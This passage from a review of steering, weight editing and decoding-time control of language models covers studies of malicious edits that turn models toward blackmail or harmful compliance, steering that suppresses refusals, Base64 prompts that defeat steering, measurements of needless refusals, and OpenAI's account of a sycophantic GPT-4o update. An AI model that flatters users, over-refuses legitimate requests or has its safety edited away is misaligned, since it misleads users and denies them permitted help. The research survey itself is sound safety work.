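| None | 70.0 | 29.8 | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| ITI, balanced | 81.6 | 59.4 | 70.5 | 27.2 |
| AUSteer, balanced | 83.9 | 70.6 | 77.2 | 30.2 |
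| AUSteer, most refusals | 81.9 | 93.0 | 87.5 | 16.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 95.1 | 81.2 | 88.2 | 28.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.6 | 30.9 | 50.3 | 35.0 |

Steer2Edit raised refusals by 38 percentage points and lowered task accuracy by 7.5 points, about a fifth of the unedited model's accuracy. This was a better trade-off than most of the steering methods offered. AUSteer's balanced setting kept slightly more accuracy but produced fewer refusals. ITI and AUSteer also select parts of the model, so part of Steer2Edit's advantage over ordinary steering may come from the selection and not from changing weights. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not separate the two effects.

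The search ranked candidate settings by refusal rate, so the chosen settings also favoured refusals. A variant with a different input direction refused 66.4 percent of the attacks and kept 34.4 percent task accuracy, almost as high as the unedited model's. A developer who cared more about task accuracy might prefer that variant.

Spreading the edit over every component broke both models. Llama's refusal rate fell to 0.05 percent and its task accuracy to 6.3 percent, and Mistral scored zero on both. Refusals fell because the models could no longer do even ordinary tasks, not because they had become obedient. Counting refusals has an advantage here over checking for harmful content, because broken text does not count as a refusal.

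#### Needless refusals and larger models

To see whether the edited model refused too much, Sun and colleagues used about 1,000 harmless requests that sound risky. The unedited Llama was already overcautious, refusing 60.1 percent of them. After editing with Steer2Edit, it refused 66.4 percent of them and 88.1 percent of the attacks. With ordinary steering, at a strength that produced about as many needless refusals, the model refused only 60.5 percent of the attacks. Stronger steering raised that to 80.1 percent, but the model then also refused 76.0 percent of the harmless requests. Steer2Edit therefore separated harmful from harmless requests better than steering did.

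The edit reduced accuracy by very different amounts in different models. In Llama-2-70B-Chat, which is ten times the size of the usual test models, it raised refusals from 66.6 to 97.0 percent, but lowered task accuracy from 51.8 to 35.7 percent and almost halved the mathematics score. Steering the same model at a strength of 1 gave 78.9 percent refusals and 48.1 percent accuracy. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also processes images, the edit raised refusals from 73.9 to 98.2 percent and lowered accuracy on text tasks by less than one point. The two models differ in more than size, so these results do not show that the edit reduces accuracy more in larger models.

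### Truthfulness and shorter reasoning

Sun and colleagues also used Steer2Edit to make models more truthful. The test, based on TruthfulQA, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a true answer than to a plausible false one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 40.3 to 53.1 percent, but its task accuracy fell from 65.8 to 62.7 percent. At equal task accuracy, Steer2Edit beat the best of the three main steering methods by 9.8 percent on average over two models. AlphaEdit again had almost no effect, scoring 39.9 percent.

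The gain is hard to interpret. With two answers to choose from, guessing would score 50 percent, so the edit moved the model from below chance to slightly above it. When Sun and colleagues spread the edit over every component of the same model, its accuracy on all the other tasks fell to zero, yet it scored 58 percent for truthfulness, higher than with the proper edit. A better score on this test therefore does not prove that the model would write more truthful answers.

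The results also depend on which model labels the examples used to build the steering vector. The original labels came from QwQ-32B. Labels from Claude Opus 4.6 matched 84 percent of them, and an edit based on the Claude labels gave a truthfulness score of 50.6 percent with no loss of task accuracy. Truthfulness improved with both sets of labels, but the balance between truthfulness and task accuracy differed.

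The third target was shorter reasoning in models that write long chains of thought before answering. The edit cut Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning on competition mathematics problems from about 6,700 tokens to about 4,100. CAA and ODESteer barely shortened it. Sun and colleagues attribute this to where the behaviour is located in the network. The successful edits changed many feed-forward neurons across the network, while CAA and ODESteer each act at a single layer.

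The paper describes the edited models' accuracy as comparable, but it probably fell on the hardest questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the edited Qwen model scored 44.4 percent. With a variant of the edit that shortened the reasoning less, it scored 67.5 percent, so the unedited model could probably score about as high.

### Did fine-tuning get a fair trial?

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the data used to make the steering vectors. Full fine-tuning increased refusals but often made the models refuse ordinary requests too, and Mistral lost the most ability. Rank-one LoRA had very little effect on safety, truthfulness or reasoning length.

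This outcome was likely because the safety training data consisted only of refusals of harmful requests, and a model that refuses everything fits such data perfectly. Steer2Edit also used helpful answers to harmless requests, which its steering vector compares with the refusals. Adding these answers to the fine-tuning data would have shown the model when not to refuse. Rank one is also the smallest LoRA possible, and LoRA readily changed behaviour in the experiments on reported stance.

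The comparison shows only that, with small sets of examples, Steer2Edit got better results using answers with and without the desired behaviour than fine-tuning did using the desired answers alone. Sun and colleagues themselves say that the weaknesses of fine-tuning are most evident with so little data. A company training a model for safety would normally use far more data and include harmless requests.

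The earlier DINM comparison may have the same problem. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the quiz accuracy of the base Mistral model but had little effect on that of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had already trained to answer questions and refuse harmful ones. A base model fine-tuned mainly on refusals may start to refuse quiz questions too, as DINM's edited models sometimes did.

The training recipe also matters a great deal, so a single poor result for DPO can reflect the recipe as much as the method. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) tested DPO on pairs of safer and less safe answers. A 7-billion-parameter base Mistral model gave safe answers 45.2 percent of the time with standard DPO and 82.1 percent with POET, a version of the training that puts more emphasis on the first tokens of each answer. According to the paper, refusals and compliant answers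 usually differ from the first few words onward, so training has the most to gain there.

These experiments also combine editing with safety fine-tuning, since the edits to Llama-2-7B-Chat were made to a model that Meta had already fine-tuned for safety. Before editing, that model gave safe answers to 84 percent of SafeEdit's harmful questions without an attack prompt, compared with 50 percent for the base Mistral model. Meta's fine-tuning probably accounts for much of the difference.

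### Editing moral choices

Safe behaviour involves more than refusal, because a model acting as an agent for a user also has to choose between actions. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) edited models to change these choices, a technique they call Behavior Editing. In one example, a model is asked how it would behave as a security guard who witnesses shoplifting. Its original answer is to stop the shoplifter and call the authorities, but after a malicious edit its answer is to blackmail the shoplifter.

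ROME requires a subject and a short target. A moral choice does not obviously have either, so Huang and colleagues treat a brief description of the situation as the subject and the action as the target. A second kind of edit takes an action as the subject and changes the model's judgement of it, for example from wrong to acceptable.

Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,001 scenarios from ten existing datasets, arranged in three tiers:

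- recognising that a situation raises a moral question
- judging fairly clear cases, such as whether to take credit for a classmate's work
- choosing in ambiguous cases, such as a doctor whose patient's family asks for euthanasia

The main editing methods were ROME and FT-M, which trains one layer. The third, in-context editing, states the desired behaviour in the prompt. Huang and colleagues tried all three on open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but only in-context editing on commercial models whose weights they could not change.

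ROME and FT-M reliably changed the targeted choices, towards good or bad behaviour, and usually did better than the prompt. Huang and colleagues report the success rates in bar charts without exact figures, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. In further tests, LoRA and two other editors were about as effective. On commercial models, prompts for good behaviour worked much better than prompts for bad behaviour, which were less effective on newer models. These results don't show whether editing a commercial model's weights would succeed.

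In these tests, models only describe what they would do. An agent that says it would report a theft might behave differently in the middle of a long task, and Huang and colleagues leave that question open.

#### Spread beyond the edited scenario

A single edit also changed the models' moral accuracy on scenarios it did not target. Malicious edits lowered accuracy across several datasets and all three tiers. Accuracy changed most on questions about justice and virtue and least on questions about duties.

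Huang and colleagues present this spread as an ability to shift a model's "global moral alignment", but their formal definition of the task requires the edited model to behave exactly as before on every input outside the target. By that definition, the spread is a failure of locality. A developer who corrects one choice cannot assume that the others will stay the same, and one malicious edit can do harm beyond its target.

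Ordinary ability tests would not reveal the change. In the extended version of *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), no edit moved Llama-3-8B's score on any of four knowledge and reasoning tests by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Graham and colleagues found the same pattern with fine-tuning, which shifted a model's politics without changing its performance in mathematics.

However, one of the four tests, grade-school mathematics, could hardly have detected damage. The unedited model scored 99.6 percent, while Sun and colleagues measured 74.7 percent for the same model on the same dataset. The test must have used easier questions or more lenient scoring, and small losses of ability are hard to see when nearly every answer counts as correct.

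### Control while the model writes

SafeInfer, the decoding-time method of Banerjee and colleagues, works in two steps. It first adds a steering vector built from safe answers, then lowers the scores of tokens that a deliberately harmful model favours. Banerjee and colleagues tested the steps separately and together on six sets of harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human experts in more than 93 percent of the cases they checked. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on two of the sets, so lower is better:

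| Method | AdvBench, Llama 2 | TechHazardQA, Llama 2 | AdvBench, Mistral | TechHazardQA, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 43.0 | 65.0 | 72.4 |
| Steering only | 14.6 | 45.6 | 54.2 | 70.4 |
| Token scores only | 1.9 | 8.9 | 22.3 | 50.6 |
| Both | 2.7 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 48.3 |

Token-score control produced nearly all of the reduction in harmful answers. Steering alone helped a little on AdvBench and hardly at all on TechHazardQA, and adding it to token-score control changed the results by less than three points in any column. The full method was far more effective on Llama 2 than on Mistral, which still gave harmful answers to almost half of the TechHazardQA requests.

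SafeInfer had small side effects on Llama 2. Accuracy fell from 46.9 to 46.5 percent on the MMLU exam questions and from 22.3 to 22.1 percent on grade-school mathematics, while the rate of needless refusals rose from 17.8 to 20.1 percent. SafeDecoding, another method, which boosts the scores of tokens typical of safety warnings, raised the refusal rate to 80.3 percent. SafeInfer also reduced Llama 2's share of harmful answers under five kinds of attack, from between 29 and 68 percent to 7 percent or less.

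One of the six test sets, HarmEval, also supplied the examples for the steering vector and the training data for the harmful model. SafeInfer's score on HarmEval may therefore overstate its effectiveness, particularly for Llama 2, where harmful answers fell from 21.6 to 1.1 percent. The other five sets don't have this problem.

Banerjee and colleagues then applied SafeInfer to a version of Llama 2 whose factual knowledge they had edited with ROME. The edited model gave more harmful answers than the original on three of the six sets and fewer on the other three. On one set the rate rose from 31.6 to 43.6 percent, and on another it fell from 49.1 to 24.5 percent. An edit meant to update facts can evidently make a model more or less safe. Decoding-time control can limit the damage without undoing the edit. With SafeInfer, the edited model gave no harmful answers on four of the sets, and at most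 6.3 percent of its answers were harmful on the other two.

### Decoding-time control against preference training

SafeInfer's tests compare it only with other decoding-time methods. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares decoding-time methods and preference training on the same test. It uses two models of about 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, after supervised fine-tuning on general instructions.

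Their method, LARA, starts from two learned scores for an answer y to a request x, a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harm. It combines them into one:

score = r(x, y) − λc(x, y)

Suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a safer one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0. The riskier answer scores higher when λ = 0.2 (2.6 against 2.0), and the safer answer scores higher when λ = 0.6 (2.0 against 1.8).

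Developers usually choose λ by trial and error. LARA calculates it from a limit on average harm. For a given λ, the ideal distribution of answers is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp((r − λc)/β)

which is the optimum of reinforcement learning from human feedback with r − λc in place of r. As λ rises, the average harm under this distribution falls at a rate equal to the average variance of c divided by β. A variance is never negative, so average harm can never rise with λ. A simple search on a small set of requests can then find the smallest λ that respects the limit. For Llama it was 0.6. The limit applies only to the average, so a few very harmful answers could still get through.

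Chittepu and colleagues used this score in two ways. Best-of-N generates several complete answers with the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Token-level methods, like FUDGE, use the score to adjust each next-token probability. The calculated λ is only a reasonable guess for token-level methods, because nobody can sum over every possible ending of an unfinished answer.

The preference-trained competitors were SafeDPO, a version of DPO with a safety constraint, and Safe-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning with separate models for helpfulness and harm. All methods answered the same 1,024 test questions. For Llama, learned judges of helpfulness and harm gave this picture:

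- Safe-RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and safety.
- Best-of-N was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as safe.
- The token-level methods were safer than the starting model but less helpful.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, Safe-RLHF still came first and Best-of-N was about level with SafeDPO. But changing λ made almost no difference to Best-of-N, even at λ = 0, which ignores harm entirely. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini confuses helpfulness with harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned judges. That is plausible, but the learned judges are the same kind of model as the ones that select the answers, so they may make the same errors. The benefit of tuning λ is therefore less certain than the overall ranking.

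The difference in results between the token-level methods is consistent with the difficulty, described earlier, of judging unfinished text. ARGS, one of the weakest, scores partial answers with a reward model trained only to judge complete ones. CD-Q, the strongest, trains a model to predict how good the finished answer will be. Choosing among complete answers still worked better than guiding each token, but it requires generating several answers for every request.

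Preference training and decoding-time control can also work together. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) takes a model trained with DPO and the version from before that training, and favours tokens that DPO has made more probable:

score = log π_DPO − log π_SFT

The method resembles DExperts, with the DPO model as the expert and the earlier version as the anti-expert. Both methods consider only tokens that are already fairly probable, because the difference between the two models is unreliable for rare tokens. The method amplifies the changes DPO made to the model, so it still needs the preference training that other decoding-time methods are meant to avoid.

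## Stress tests and later training

In most of the safety experiments, each method worked under the conditions its developers had tuned it for. But a company that releases an edited or steered model may need to make several edits to it, its users will write in other languages and formats, and its customers may train it further. A few studies have tested these situations, all on models with at most 14 billion parameters.

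### Answers that count as safe because they are broken

In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) re-examined DINM, which had produced far more safe answers than other methods in its original tests. They used DINM and FT-M to edit six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Many answers that counted as safe were not refusals. For example, an edited model could reply "Car. Car. Car. Car." to a request for instructions on hacking a cash machine.

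They call this pseudo-detoxification. The model seems safer only because it has stopped writing sensible text. Safety classifiers miss the problem because they test for harmful content, and a repeated word contains none. Dong and colleagues built a detector that flags a text if one token dominates it, the same phrases recur throughout, or it ends in a loop. The detector catches only extreme repetition, so other kinds of broken text still count as safe.

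With one strong setting, DINM eliminated nearly all unsafe answers to 50 harmful requests, but Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B then wrote almost entirely repetitive text. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition. The original DINM tests recorded a loss of fluency but scored it separately from safety, so the safety scores alone did not measure how many safe answers were readable.

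### Stronger edits break more text

DINM and FT-M both edit by training, so an edit's strength depends on the number of training steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Dong and colleagues tried five learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.001, with 1 to 15 steps each. In Mistral-7B, high rates eliminated almost all unsafe answers but made the text highly repetitive. At low rates, unsafe answers gradually became rarer and repetition increased with more steps, but safety levelled off before the model was reliably safe. The same trade-off appeared with both methods in the other models, except in Qwen2-7B edited with DINM.

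They therefore counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures and looked for the settings with the fewest. For DINM, these were:

| Model | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.0001 | 14 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.00005 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00005 | 2 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.00005 | 12 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0005 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0005 | 13 |

The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps roughly measures an edit's total strength. By this measure, the best edit for Qwen2-7B was 65 times as strong as the best one for Mistral-7B, so a setting that suits one model could easily ruin another. The tuned settings also did not carry over reliably to new requests. When Dong and colleagues switched to a test set drawn partly from another benchmark, the edits had different effects in English, and some worked much less well.

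### Several edits in one model

The original DINM tests restored the model after each edit. A developer who wants to fix several problems has to keep the earlier edits, so Dong and colleagues applied ten DINM edits in a row, each for a different harmful request. After every edit, they tested the model on all ten. If the edits worked together, failures should have fallen steadily.

That happened only in Llama 2. Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became severely repetitive. Ministral-8B kept writing normally, but the edits interfered with one another and unsafe answers increased. Qwen2-7B improved at first but got worse after more than eight edits.

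With ten requests, one changed answer moves the failure rate by ten percentage points and can interrupt a steady fall. Dong and colleagues also tried only one order of edits. They argue that a robust method should work in any order, so one failure reveals a weakness. That is reasonable for the five models that failed, but Llama 2 might also fail with a different order.

### Editing in one language and testing in another

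Dong and colleagues translated 100 attacks from English into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. They first edited and tested the models in the same language. Only DINM on Qwen2-7B worked consistently in all nine languages. On the other models, DINM was much less effective, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and some edits made a model less safe.

They then edited the models in English and tested them in the other languages. Again, Qwen2-7B with DINM was the main success, and for most other models the protection did not transfer well. Most of these results appear only in charts, but the paper gives exact numbers of unsafe answers out of 100 for Qwen2-7B in English and Chinese:

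| Edited in | Tested in | No edit | DINM | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 84 | 7 | 31 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 5 | 82 |
| English | Chinese | 86 | 3 | 41 |

Editing with FT-M in Chinese hardly reduced the number of unsafe answers in Chinese, while editing in English halved it. Dong and colleagues say that FT-M shows little evidence of transfer between languages, which doesn't fit the English-to-Chinese result. One possible explanation is pseudo-detoxification, since these counts leave out repetition and FT-M made Qwen2-7B repetitive in the earlier tests.

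Two human annotators agreed with the automatic safety judge on at least 95 percent of these answers. However, they checked only answers from Qwen2-7B, the model with the least repetition, so the judge may be less reliable for the other models.

Steering also has weaknesses across languages. In SteerScope's tests with concepts, steering usually kept its intended effect but lowered the quality of the answers, whereas most of the edits to prevent harmful answers lost their intended effect.

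### Knowledge edits that weaken safety

Edits unrelated to safety can also affect it. ROME edits to Llama 2's factual knowledge had already made it give harmful answers more often in some cases and less often in others. In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested much longer sequences of edits. Before editing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 12.3 percent of harmful questions, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct to 9.7 percent.

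Harmless factual edits weakened safety slowly. In Llama, the share of unsafe answers with AlphaEdit was still 12.3 percent after 500 edits, rose to 21.0 percent after 2,000 and was 17.9 percent after 2,500. With MEMIT, it reached only 14.9 percent after 2,500 edits. In Qwen, 3,500 edits with MEMIT raised the share to 10.7 percent, while the same number with AlphaEdit made the model collapse. Safety probably declined because these methods protect the model's behaviour on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, which contains few harmful requests, so they do not specifically preserve the model's refusals.

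Malicious edits did far more damage. Wang and colleagues took 500 harmful prompts from a public dataset and used GPT-5 to write a compliant answer to each, such as "Yes" to "Are you a racist?" These answers became the targets of the edits, which they mixed with factual edits in sequences of 1,000. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, including the results for SAME, the safer editing method the paper proposes.

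| Share of malicious edits | AlphaEdit, Llama | MEMIT, Llama | SAME, Llama | AlphaEdit, Qwen | MEMIT, Qwen | SAME, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.0 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| 5% | 45.0 | 25.9 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| 20% | 54.1 | 50.0 | 31.7 | 53.6 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| 50% | 61.1 | 55.4 | 43.7 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

In Llama edited with AlphaEdit, 50 malicious edits among 1,000 tripled the share of unsafe answers. A company that accepts corrections from users could therefore weaken its model's safety by letting a few malicious ones through.

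Qwen edited with AlphaEdit seems to become safer when the share of malicious edits rises from 20 to 50 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to over-editing, which damaged the model's general knowledge and made its answers vague. That would be another case of a damaged model being mistaken for a safe one. But GPT-5's average rating of the answers' harmfulness only fell from 3.41 to 3.36, and it should have fallen further if many harmful answers had become vague.

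#### How SAME protects safety

SAME changes the usual editing procedure in three places, all based on how the model processes harmful questions. To prepare, Wang and colleagues put each question to the model twice, once with an instruction to answer whatever the question and once with an instruction to refuse if it is harmful. They then fit a linear function T that converts the activation from the first case into the activation from the second. For any activation h, the safety direction is

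d = (T(h) − h) / ‖T(h) − h‖

If h is (1, 2) and T(h) is (4, 6), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and d is (0.6, 0.8).

The edit uses this direction, d, twice. The optimiser's search for an activation that produces the new fact includes a small bonus for moving along d, and the formula for the weight change then includes a similar bonus. The third change extends AlphaEdit's protected set, which normally covers general knowledge, to include harmful questions that the original model answered safely.

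The extended protected set may matter more than the safety direction. When 20 percent of the edits in Qwen were malicious, SAME without the safety direction gave 13.3 percent unsafe answers, compared with 10.6 percent for the full method and 53.6 percent for AlphaEdit. The direction contributed more in Llama, where leaving it out raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7 to 42.0 percent.

SAME reduces the damage but does not always prevent it. After 100 edits, all malicious, Qwen gave 10.6 percent unsafe answers and Llama 25.7 percent. Llama's share was double that of the unedited model, although Wang and colleagues describe both results as very close to those of the unedited models. They also acknowledge that SAME may not stop someone from inserting false information that looks harmless, such as wrong medical advice, because it only detects content that resembles a harmful request.

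### What steering changes besides its target

Steering has had a similar test in *SteeringSafety*, where Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to make fewer factual errors, to show less social bias, or to stop refusing harmful requests. Then they measured a wide range of other behaviours, using 18 datasets in total. Two formulas summarise the results:

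effectiveness = average of (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

entanglement = √(average of (new score − old score)²)

Effectiveness measures how much of the possible improvement in the target behaviour the method achieved. Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.80, out of a maximum of 1, gives an effectiveness of 0.5. Entanglement measures how much all the other scores change. If two other scores change by 0.03 and −0.04, entanglement is about 0.035. Because the changes are squared, an unintended improvement counts the same as an equally large loss.

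Reasoning hardly changed, with an average entanglement below 2 percentage points for every target. Changes were much larger in social behaviours such as flattering the user, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations, where a score fell by 76 percent in the worst case. Entanglement for social behaviours and for moral and political judgement averaged above 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. The extreme figures come from hundreds of combinations of method, model and behaviour, so the averages are a better guide to what a developer should expect.

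The political changes are particularly relevant to controlling stance because they were unintended. When Siu and colleagues steered models to stop contradicting the documents they had been given, Gemma agreed more often with left-leaning statements and Llama with right-leaning ones. Across the benchmark, steering against factual errors moved political answers by up to 28 points to the left and 25 points to the right. A developer who tested only for accuracy would miss such a shift.

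Side effects also varied between methods with the same target. Two methods made Llama invent fewer facts, but one also reduced contradictions with the documents while the other increased them. Some side effects were also counterintuitive. Suppressing refusals made Llama much more biased and worse at moral judgement but had little effect on either in Qwen. Siu and colleagues suggest that overlap between the directions for different concepts causes these side effects, but they did not test this.

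#### Limiting the side effects

By default, the benchmark filters out steering settings that change the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering was often more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

A gate can recover part of the loss. Siu and colleagues replaced the filter with CAST, a gate that allows steering only when the prompt resembles the target kind of request. For refusals, CAST was as effective as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. For bias, it worked poorly because the test questions looked too much like ordinary requests, and CAST steered when it should not have. Even with the gate, steering Llama to stay faithful to its documents left it more biased, worse at moral judgement and more willing to answer harmful requests.

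### Steering when conditions change

Developers normally set a steering vector's strength once rather than for each prompt. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one strength for each method and model, and keeps it when the test conditions change. The paper reports results for four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each model chooses between two answers, and the main score is the average probability it gives to the target answer, so guessing scores about 0.5.

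These are the scores for CAA when the target is refusal:

| Condition | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Steering | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Vector built from a tenth of the data | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Added text about an official evaluation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Options numbered, not lettered | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
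| Added rule to side with humans | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Question encoded in Base64 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Using a tenth of the data made almost no difference here, although the paper lists scarce data among the conditions that weaken steering. Changing the prompt had larger effects, which differed between models. The official-sounding text raised the score for the larger Llama model but lowered it for Qwen.

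Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits, brought every model down to about 0.5. Ding and colleagues treat this as a failure of steering, but the models may have been unable to read the question. The results for changed prompts don't include a test of the unsteered models under the same conditions, which would show whether a changed prompt weakened the steering or changed the model's answers by itself.

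The benchmark also gives each method a verdict at three gates:

- **Control:** the average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and be at least 0.15 higher than without steering, with further limits on accuracy and stability.
- **Ability:** accuracy on general tests may fall by at most 2 percentage points.
- **Robustness:** under the worst condition, the score must stay at or above 80 percent of its normal steered value.

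Ding and colleagues give full verdicts on refusal for two methods, CAA and a vector derived from a linear classifier, each tested on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the control gate. CAA passed the ability gate on every model and the classifier vector on none. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

That one pass is misleading. With Base64, Gemma's score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, or 83 percent of its normal value. The smaller Llama model's score fell from 0.77 to 0.51, or 66 percent, so it failed despite ending with the higher score. Any method with a normal score of 0.625 or less can fall to the level of guessing and still pass, so the rule favours steering that had little effect to begin with.

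The control gate is also strict. CAA narrowly failed it in the smaller Llama model, raising the score by 0.12 when 0.15 was required. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting separate development data, and slightly different thresholds could change some verdicts. The measured losses of ability are firmer evidence. In the smaller Llama model, a vector along the main direction of variation between contrasting examples lowered accuracy by 14 to 20 points on three of four general tests, while CAA left accuracy almost unchanged.

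### Whether edits survive later training

Further training could undo a weight edit, whereas a developer can still use a steering vector afterward or recompute it for the new model. Glass and colleagues tested whether a weight edit survives, using one that strengthens a direction associated with brief answers. They edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained one copy of each edited model with supervised fine-tuning on about 262,000 general examples and another with reinforcement learning from a reward model. Both kinds of training could change every weight.

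The table shows the average length in tokens of answers to 300 questions, each with a request to be very brief:

| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
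| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

On average, the edit kept most of its effect after supervised fine-tuning, but this varied by model. The three Llama models still gave short answers, and two of them gave shorter answers than before the training. Qwen lost most of the effect, though its answers were already brief, and SOLAR lost all of it.

All five edited models still gave short answers after reinforcement learning. The unedited models averaged 95.9 tokens after the same training, so most of the brevity came from the edit. Glass and colleagues report no such check on answer length for supervised fine-tuning, so some of the changes in that column may not be due to the edit.

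Edits that changed how often models refuse requests lost much of their effect after supervised fine-tuning but very little after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also used different data, fewer than half as many training steps and a learning rate one tenth as high, so this does not mean it is gentler in general. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training method. They think an edit's durability depends on how strongly later training pushes against the behaviour. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not vary that pressure systematically.

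#### How behaviour returns while the edit remains

The obvious explanation for a lost effect is that training moved the edited weights back, but Glass and colleagues found almost no sign of this. If E is the change made by the edit and U is the change made by later training, the fraction of the edit that training reversed is

−(U·E) / ‖E‖²

Suppose an edit changed two weights by (2, 0) and training then changed them by (−0.01, 0.5). The fraction is 0.02/4, or 0.5 percent, even though training changed the second weight much more than the first. Across all 20 combinations of model, edit and training, the largest fraction was 0.79 percent and the average was 0.09 percent.

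The original behaviour can return even if the edit remains in place, because many weights contribute to it. Suppose a model's tendency to stop early is the sum of 1 from the edited matrices and 1 from everything else, and the edit raises the first number to 4, for a total of 5. Training on longer answers could bring the total back to 2 by lowering the 4 to 1, which would reverse the edit. It could also lower the other contribution from 1 to −2, which would leave the edit in place but cancel its effect. Gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce the loss, so it won't necessarily restore the edited ones to their old values.

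Glass and colleagues did not trace which parts of the models compensated for the edit. They measured only the matrices it had changed, which were the attention output and second feed-forward matrices. Training changed the weights in these matrices 2.9 times as much along the steering direction as along a random direction. But in the runs where they could compare this change directly with the original weight pattern, the two were nearly perpendicular, so the change did little to restore the pattern.

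They also suspect that the recovered behaviour no longer depends on the original direction. If so, repeating the same edit after training would not bring the effect back, but they have not tested this. Their tests did not cover LoRA, which customers use more often than full fine-tuning, or edits made with ROME, DINM or Steer2Edit. Developers can't confirm that an edit still works by inspecting the weights, because the edit can be almost intact in a model that behaves as if it had never been edited. They have to test the model's behaviour again after each round of training.

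## What released systems have shown

Public evidence about control in commercial systems is much more limited than the laboratory evidence. It consists mainly of three cases without control groups, and the companies involved supply most of the details. These cases can show that an effect occurs in a widely used system, but not how often it occurs or which method is most prone to it. They are also unrepresentative, because controls that work as intended rarely make the news.

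### Golden Gate Claude: activation steering

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to an altered version of its Claude 3 Sonnet model. Its researchers had found a feature, a combination of neurons that activates when the model processes text about the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture of it, and strengthened it. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, most replies then mentioned the bridge, even when it had little to do with the question. Asked how to spend $10, the model suggested paying the bridge toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. The programmer Simon Willison reported in a post, also called *Golden Gate Claude*, that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

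Anthropic calls this "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. It was precise in amplifying a single concept, but not in which answers it affected. Anthropic wanted to demonstrate the feature's influence and did not try to confine it, so the effect might have spread less with weaker or gated steering. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes these early experiments as qualitative, so there are no figures for how far the effect spread.

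Anthropic announced the change, so nobody had to detect it. The company took the model offline after 24 hours. It has also offered some developers a trial service for adjusting Claude's features. Anthropic states on the sign-up form that the service is "not intended for production use".

### GPT-4o: fine-tuning

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

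For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 1.0. If the ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.88 to 0.68. If they count for 50 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.70, so training favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

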